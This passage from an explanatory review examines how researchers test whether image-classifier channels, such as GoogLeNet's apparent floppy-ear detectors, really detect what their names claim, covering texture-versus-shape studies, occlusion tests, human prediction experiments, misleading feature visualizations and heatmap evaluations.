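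The result also depends on which parts of the image a method can edit. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), which tests classifiers trained on ImageNet, first uses attribution to pick the region to change. This keeps the edit small, but if that region is the head, the test can't show that changing the coat on the dog's back would have been enough to change the prediction.

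Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, object that existing methods need an additional classifier that works on noisy images. They instead build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of concepts that people can interpret. This could make an edit such as "raise the ears" easier to control. But the images would then explain the built-in classifier, and the explanation may not apply to an ordinary network such as GoogLeNet. No study seems to have used diffusion models to measure how much ears affect the choice between dog breeds.

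### Ear shape or fur texture

A channel that looks like an ear detector may respond to soft fur, which covers most floppy ears. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether classifiers generally rely more on surface patterns than on shapes. It used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The table gives the share of answers that matched each cue, excluding answers that matched neither.

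| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet, the network in the Labrador case, followed the texture more than twice as often as the shape. That is a reason to check whether its floppy-ear channels still respond when an ear keeps its outline but loses its fur. The experiment doesn't show which cue the network uses to tell breeds apart, because it put all dogs in one category.

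Training affects how much a network prefers texture to shape. Geirhos's team redrew ImageNet in the styles of randomly selected paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape in 81% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted. The team trained another ResNet-50 on both versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on the ordinary photographs. Its first guess was right for 76.7% of those photographs, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

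Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took the opposite approach and built classifiers that can't use overall shape. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that score each small patch of the photograph separately and average the results:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} e_k(p)$$

where $e_k(p)$ is the evidence for class $k$ in patch $p$, and $P$ is the number of patches. Moving the patches around wouldn't change the score. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, the right class was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of photographs. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, at 80.5%.

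Allowing five guesses makes this a weak test for breeds, since a network that listed five retriever breeds for every Labrador could be right each time. The result also doesn't show whether the network relies on ears or fur. A patch 33 pixels wide might hold a whole ear if the dog is far away, or only the ear's edge and some fur in a close-up. A BagNet can't check that the ear hangs beside a head, as the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 can. An "ear detector" in a BagNet would also respond to a patch of crumpled blanket that looked like an ear, wherever it lay in the image.

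BagNets show which features are sufficient for the task, but an ordinary network may use others. Brendel and Bethge found some similarities between the two. The 33-pixel BagNet's class scores had a correlation of 0.88 with VGG-16's, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled the photographs into textures.

### The reply on local shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that a preference between conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network relies on either. They also found that the supposed textures in the images Geirhos's team used still contained contours and parts of objects, and covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture cue. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons with recognisable outlines, which may have drawn their attention to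 shape.

Burgert's team instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3×3 grid disturbs the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges. The table shows the percentage of normal accuracy that remained on 16 broad categories for people and three networks, including ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional design.

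| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, which would include the outline of an ear. But by their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so the larger loss of accuracy from shuffling may come partly from its being the stronger treatment. The comparison between networks is more reliable because they all received the same images. It suggests that modern training makes a ResNet-50 less dependent on intact parts.

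Shuffling the pieces of a six-by-six grid ruined the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50, even though the pieces are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than a BagNet's patches. This is compatible with the BagNet results because a BagNet learns during training to classify images from small patches. Its patches also overlap, so an ear cut off by one patch may fit inside the next. The ordinary ResNet-50 was trained on intact photographs and encountered cut ears and artificial edges for the first time during the test.

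Burgert's team also tested models on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the breeds lost the most performance from shuffling and little from smoothing. This suggests that local shape matters for breeds too, although that shape could be an eye or a snout as easily as an ear. A ResNet-50 trained only on the breeds was more sensitive to smoothing and to the loss of colour.

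In these tests, 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes depended more on local shape than on texture, but the Chesapeake Bay retriever, which has a wavy coat, was among the classes that relied unusually heavily on texture. A researcher who finds a channel that seems to detect ears and matters for this breed would therefore have particular reason to test it on a patch of coat without an ear.

### Backgrounds and bystanders

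A classifier can also use something that isn't part of the animal. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that gave a BagNet the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because people often hold up a tench to be photographed. A channel that detects fingers would be a part detector, but the part would belong to a human. In the ten randomly chosen photographs for which Brendel and Bethge show maps of the evidence, the background contributed little, so classifiers don't always depend on it.

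Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for harmful cases of this kind across ImageNet. A spurious feature is one that often accompanies a class in the training photographs without belonging to it. The team split the classifier's internal features into components and visualized them to find likely spurious features without having people label pixels. They then confirmed that the harmful feature alone could make the classifier predict the class. They also assembled a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, for measuring how strongly any ImageNet classifier relies on such features.

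The equivalent test for a dog breed would use photographs of the breed's typical setting with no dog in them. If the network labeled an empty snowy field "Siberian husky", snow would be enough to produce that label. Ears could still affect the label when a husky is present, because a network can use ears and background together, as the ResNet-50 that told malamutes from huskies seemed to do.

To separate the effects of the ears and the background, a researcher would change each independently. The table shows, for an invented example, how many points "Labrador" leads "Siberian husky" by. A negative number means the husky has the higher score.

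| Ears | Grass | Snow |
|---|---:|---:|
| Floppy | 6 | 1 |
| Upright | 4 | −1 |

Changing the ears changes the score by 2 points on either background, and changing the background changes it by 5. The ear change flips the label in the snow but not on the grass. A researcher who counted only changed labels would conclude that ears mattered in just one of the photographs, although their effect on the score was the same in both.

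### Covering or removing a part

The simplest edit is to cover the ear and measure how far the class score falls. This needs no generator and works on real photographs. A large fall suggests that the network used something in the covered region, but that region also contains fur and part of the head's outline. If the score hardly changes, the snout and coat may have been enough for the classification, or the outline of the patch may still reveal the ear, as in the blacked-out parts that Gonzalez-Garcia's team tested.

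The effect of covering one part can also depend on which others remain visible. Brendel and Bethge tested this by replacing a quarter of the image, in separate squares, with each square's average colour. They compared the effect of covering all the squares together with the sum of the effects of covering each one alone:

$$z(I) - z(I \text{ without all squares}) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i \big[z(I) - z(I \text{ without square } i)\big]$$

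Suppose a network adds up separate pieces of evidence. If covering an ear lowers its score by 2 points and covering the snout lowers it by 3, covering both lowers it by 5. VGG-16 came close to this when the covered squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so how much covering an ear affects their scores depends more on the rest of the photograph.

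In another test, Brendel and Bethge used a BagNet to identify the most informative patches of an image, each eight pixels square, then covered them and tested ordinary networks on the altered images. This lowered the probability of the leading class more than covering patches chosen by several attribution methods, even though those methods had access to the network under test. The drop was largest in VGG-16, while the small gaps affected deeper networks less. Covering a small region such as an ear may therefore have little effect on a deep network even when the region contains useful evidence.

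Covering part of an image can also give misleading results because the training images contained nothing like it. Geirhos and colleagues raise this problem for silhouettes and line drawings. Their networks did much worse than people on these images, but some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar style rather than the missing texture. A black rectangle on a Labrador's head removes the ear but also adds four sharp edges and a dark shape, and any of these changes could lower the Labrador score or raise another.

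Burgert's team measured how much damage such additions can do. They took the two-pixel-wide lines between the pieces of a shuffled image and laid them over the original photograph. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its normal accuracy, and shuffling the pieces reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its normal accuracy with the lines alone and 35% after shuffling. The lines hide only a little of the image and leave the dog's parts in place, so the artificial edges probably cause most of ResNet-50's loss with the lines alone.

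An occlusion test on ears therefore needs a comparison, such as covering an equally large area of the dog's shoulder with the same kind of patch. This would show only roughly how much of the drop in score comes from the patch itself, because edges near the eyes may do more harm than edges on the shoulder. Filling the gap with plausible fur avoids the black rectangle but creates a dog without an ear, which is also unlike the training photographs. Replacing a floppy ear with an upright one gives a more natural image, provided the edit leaves the coat, head and background unchanged.

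## Whether people can use these explanations to predict the network

Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to people and asking them to predict what the network, or one of its channels, will do. Someone who knows that a channel detects floppy ears should be able to predict which photographs will activate it. The main studies of this kind don't test GoogLeNet's floppy-ear channels specifically, but several use the same network and the same kind of optimized picture that researchers used to name those channels.

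### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test on channels in the middle of a network. In each trial, the participant saw two photographs, one that activates a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that activates it very weakly. Beside them were nine reference images that strongly activate the same channel and nine that weakly activate it. The references were either other photographs or optimized images made with the Olah team's method. The participant had to pick the photograph that strongly activates the channel, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

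Ten people familiar with convolutional networks did this for 45 channels. They did little better than chance without any references, but much better with either kind of reference. A second experiment, with ten experts and 13 other people, varied the number of references, and the experts did no better than the others. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the first experiment online with 130 people per condition in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

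| Test | References | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment | One strongest | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | As in the first experiment | 65% | 84% |

Photographs worked better in every comparison, although the team had included them only as a baseline. Participants in the first experiment also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. The test images were photographs too, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a channel responds to natural images.

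These percentages include lucky guesses. In a simple model, a participant knows the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guesses on the rest, so the share of correct answers is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

An accuracy of 92% then means people knew the answer 84% of the time, and 64% means they knew it only 28% of the time. The 64% figure is closer to the Labrador case, because the semantic dictionary attaches a single optimized image to each channel. The dictionary's readers could also see where in the photograph the channel responded, which may have helped them.

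The channels that researchers choose to publish don't seem to be much easier to predict than others. Nine of the 45 channels were hand-picked for being interpretable, and participants did only slightly better on them. Results varied a lot between individual channels. For one in mixed4d, the layer with the floppy-ear channels, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimized images and nine with photographs. For a channel in the last block, these numbers were reversed.

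A perfect result would not confirm the name "floppy ear". If the two photographs show a Labrador and a container ship, someone who thinks the channel detects dogs will choose as well as someone who thinks it detects floppy ears. Such easy contrasts are likely because the team used photographs from the extreme ends of each channel's range to measure the best possible performance.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

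The online study's main experiment came closer to testing whether people can tell an ear detector from a dog detector. Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and made two versions of each, one with a square placed where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where it lowered it least. Participants looked at nine reference images and were then asked to choose the version that activates the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel detects floppy ears should expect covering the ear to lower the activation more than covering the back.

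People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with optimized images. Photographs helped about as much, as did a mixture of the two and photographs that the team had blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

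Most of the success came from what people already believed about photographs. Always choosing the version that left more of the main object visible was correct on 63% of trials, and so was always choosing the version where the square hid the more uniform area. By the formula above, people knew the answer on 20% of trials without any explanation and on 34% with optimized images, so only the difference of 14 percentage points is due to the explanation.

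The squares were also too large to test a name as specific as "floppy ear". Each was 40% as wide as the photograph, so in a close-up it could cover the ear, the eye and much of the fur on the head at once. The average also obscures large differences between the 18 channels in the experiment, since people did very well on a few and worse than chance on one.

### Whether GoogLeNet's channels are special

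Olah's team studied GoogLeNet because its channels seemed unusually meaningful. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared GoogLeNet with eight newer or larger networks, including several versions of ResNet, the more recent ConvNeXt, two vision transformers, and networks trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Larger networks might have clearer channels because they don't have to store as many features in each one.

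The team used the two-photograph task to test 84 randomly selected channels from each network, with 30 people per channel. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the transformers were slightly harder. Channels were no easier to predict in more accurate classifiers or in classifiers whose decisions were more like people's.

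Optimized images were less helpful than photographs for every network the team tried them on. They worked best for GoogLeNet and for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (images altered to fool it). GoogLeNet's optimized images may therefore be unusually readable even if its channels aren't unusually meaningful. The comparison isn't quite even, because the team took GoogLeNet's channels only from the ends of its blocks but took channels from many more kinds of layer in the other convolutional networks.

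For two versions of ResNet-50, the team made the photographs less extreme by replacing the most strongly activating ones with ones at the 99th percentile of the channel's range, and made a similar change at the weak end. In the most worrying result, accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimized images. Channels that had been easy to predict with the extreme photographs were not reliably easy with the less extreme ones.

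A photograph at the 99th percentile is still a strong example. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, so only about 13,000 activate the channel more strongly. If 40 of the 1,000 classes are floppy-eared breeds, about 4% of the photographs should show floppy ears, and a good detector should still respond to them at the 99th percentile. If people can no longer predict a channel at that level, a name based on its strongest images may describe only a small part of what it does. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't repeat this harder test on GoogLeNet, so people might still be able to predict its floppy-ear channels.

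### Optimized images that mislead

A network's optimized images can also be completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered GoogLeNet so that its optimized images changed while its behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. In one example, they started from a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier $E$ whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by optimization. A new unit then combines all three:

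$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large constant. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During optimization, $E = 0$, so $A$ equals $D$. Anyone who visualizes the new unit gets a picture of a doughnut, but the unit responds to feathers in photographs and ignores doughnuts.

The team did this to every unit in the network's last layer, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ sometimes misclassified a photograph as an optimized image. In a ResNet-50, they used another method that needs no such classifier, because optimized images activate channels much more strongly than photographs do. All 512 channels in one layer then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

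Nobody suspects that Olah's team tampered with GoogLeNet. The manipulation matters because it proves that a clear picture of a floppy ear is compatible with a channel that ignores ears in photographs. Whether ordinary networks have a milder version of this problem is an empirical question, and the team tested it on an unaltered GoogLeNet. They compared the activations that an optimized image for a class produces in each layer with those that photographs of the class produce. If $s$ is this similarity, they rescaled it as

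$$\frac{s - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between photographs of the same class and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the result was close to 0. An optimized image of a cat activated these layers about as differently from photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

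This is good evidence that the network processes optimized images in an unusual way, but the images were optimized for whole classes. An image optimized for a channel in mixed4d passes through fewer layers and shows a simpler feature, so it may resemble photographs more closely.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that an optimized image can't guarantee much about a channel's other responses, even if it produces the channel's true maximum. Suppose a channel's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and we know exactly which images produce those two values. Without further assumptions, a half-hidden ear could produce anything in between. Predicting 5 minimizes the largest possible error, but the prediction could still be off by 5. The proof allows for the worst possible channel, whereas people in Borowski's experiments predicted the responses of real channels better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues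 advise using optimized images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, such as that a channel detects floppy ears.

### Heatmaps for dog breeds

Most people encounter explanations of a classifier as heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that mattered for the label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people judge if a label is correct. They recruited 320 non-experts and assigned about half to ImageNet and half to Stanford Dogs. Participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label.

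One group saw nothing more. Two groups saw heatmaps from established methods: GradCAM, which uses gradients, and Extremal Perturbation, which looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. Another group saw a control heatmap from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs from the predicted class that were most similar to the test photograph, as measured by the network's activations. The table gives the average accuracy.

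| Explanation | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the confidence score | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest photographs helped most and the heatmaps made little difference. On dogs, no explanation raised accuracy, and Extremal Perturbation and the nearest photographs significantly lowered it. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the dog images in the test, and half of those errors occurred because the team had altered the images to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any of the groups did.

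Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on an ordinary mix of unaltered photographs. They compared people's accuracy with that of an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, people who saw heatmaps beat the rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points, but people who saw only the confidence score also beat it, by 4. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse, while people who saw the nearest photographs were right 82.9% of the time.

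So the nearest photographs did badly on one mix of dog images and well on the other. A likely reason is that most explanations made people more willing to accept a label. This does little harm on ordinary dog photographs, since the network labels about 71% of them correctly and with high confidence, but it does a lot of harm when most of the labels are wrong.

According to the team, the results differed between the datasets because people know what everyday objects look like but can't tell many breeds apart. A heatmap that covers a dog's head doesn't help someone who doesn't know what a Gordon setter's head should look like. The heatmaps often marked a broad region of the body rather than a distinctive feature, and the nearest photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the right one. The explanation "It has floppy ears" would have a similar weakness. Beagles and Labradors both have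 floppy ears, so if a network mistook a beagle for a Labrador, the explanation would help someone notice the mistake only if they knew how else the two breeds differ.

Standard heatmap scores did not predict how much the heatmaps helped people judge the label. One such score is the heatmap's intersection-over-union with a box people drew around the object. Its correlation with participants' accuracy was only 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and negligible for GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on either dataset.

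### Usefulness and faithfulness

One objection to all these experiments is that they measure whether an explanation is useful to people, not whether it is faithful to the network. The dog study supports this objection, because people did about as well with the control heatmap, which contained no information about the classifier, as with GradCAM. A complete list of a network's weights, by contrast, is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict a label by hand.

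Geirhos and colleagues build their proofs on the idea that an explanation explains little if nobody can use it to predict anything. They treat understanding a channel as being able to predict its activation for a new image. This seems right as a minimum requirement, provided people who have the explanation are compared with people who don't. In the experiment with covered patches, people with an explanation were 67% accurate, which shows little understanding because people with no explanation reached 60%.

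The objection is strongest against the dog study, because its participants saw the network's label and judged whether it was true, instead of predicting the output. That judgment depends on knowing dogs as well as the network. A better test of "it saw floppy ears" would ask people how the Labrador score will change if someone edits the photograph to make the ears upright, cover them or recolour the coat. People with the explanation should predict these changes better than people with only the photograph and the label. If they don't, either the explanation is wrong or it adds nothing to what people would have guessed.

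### Scoring names automatically

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human judgements. In their own first attempts, neither how sharply a channel's activation is concentrated in one place nor how rarely the channel responds was much use for estimating how well people could predict it.

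A language model can take over both halves of the human task. One model looks at the photographs that activate a channel and proposes a name. Another sees only the name and predicts how strongly the channel will respond to new photographs. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_i$ and the actual ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

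where the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the channel. This is a stricter check than asking whether a name sounds right, or whether two AI-written summaries agree, as Liao's team did.

The score depends heavily on which photographs the test includes. The table gives an invented example with two rival names for one channel.

| Photograph | Actual activation | Predicted from "floppy ear" | Predicted from "dog" |
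|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labrador | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Beagle | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Husky | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Malamute | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the husky and the malamute, the names "floppy ear" and "dog" lead to the same predictions, and both score 0.99. When they are included, "floppy ear" scores 0.98 and "dog" only 0.57. A random sample of ImageNet would contain some upright-eared dogs, but about seven photographs in eight would show no dog, so a poor name could still get a respectable score. Testing "floppy ear" against "soft brown fur" would require photographs of crumpled blankets and of floppy-eared dogs with short or pale coats.
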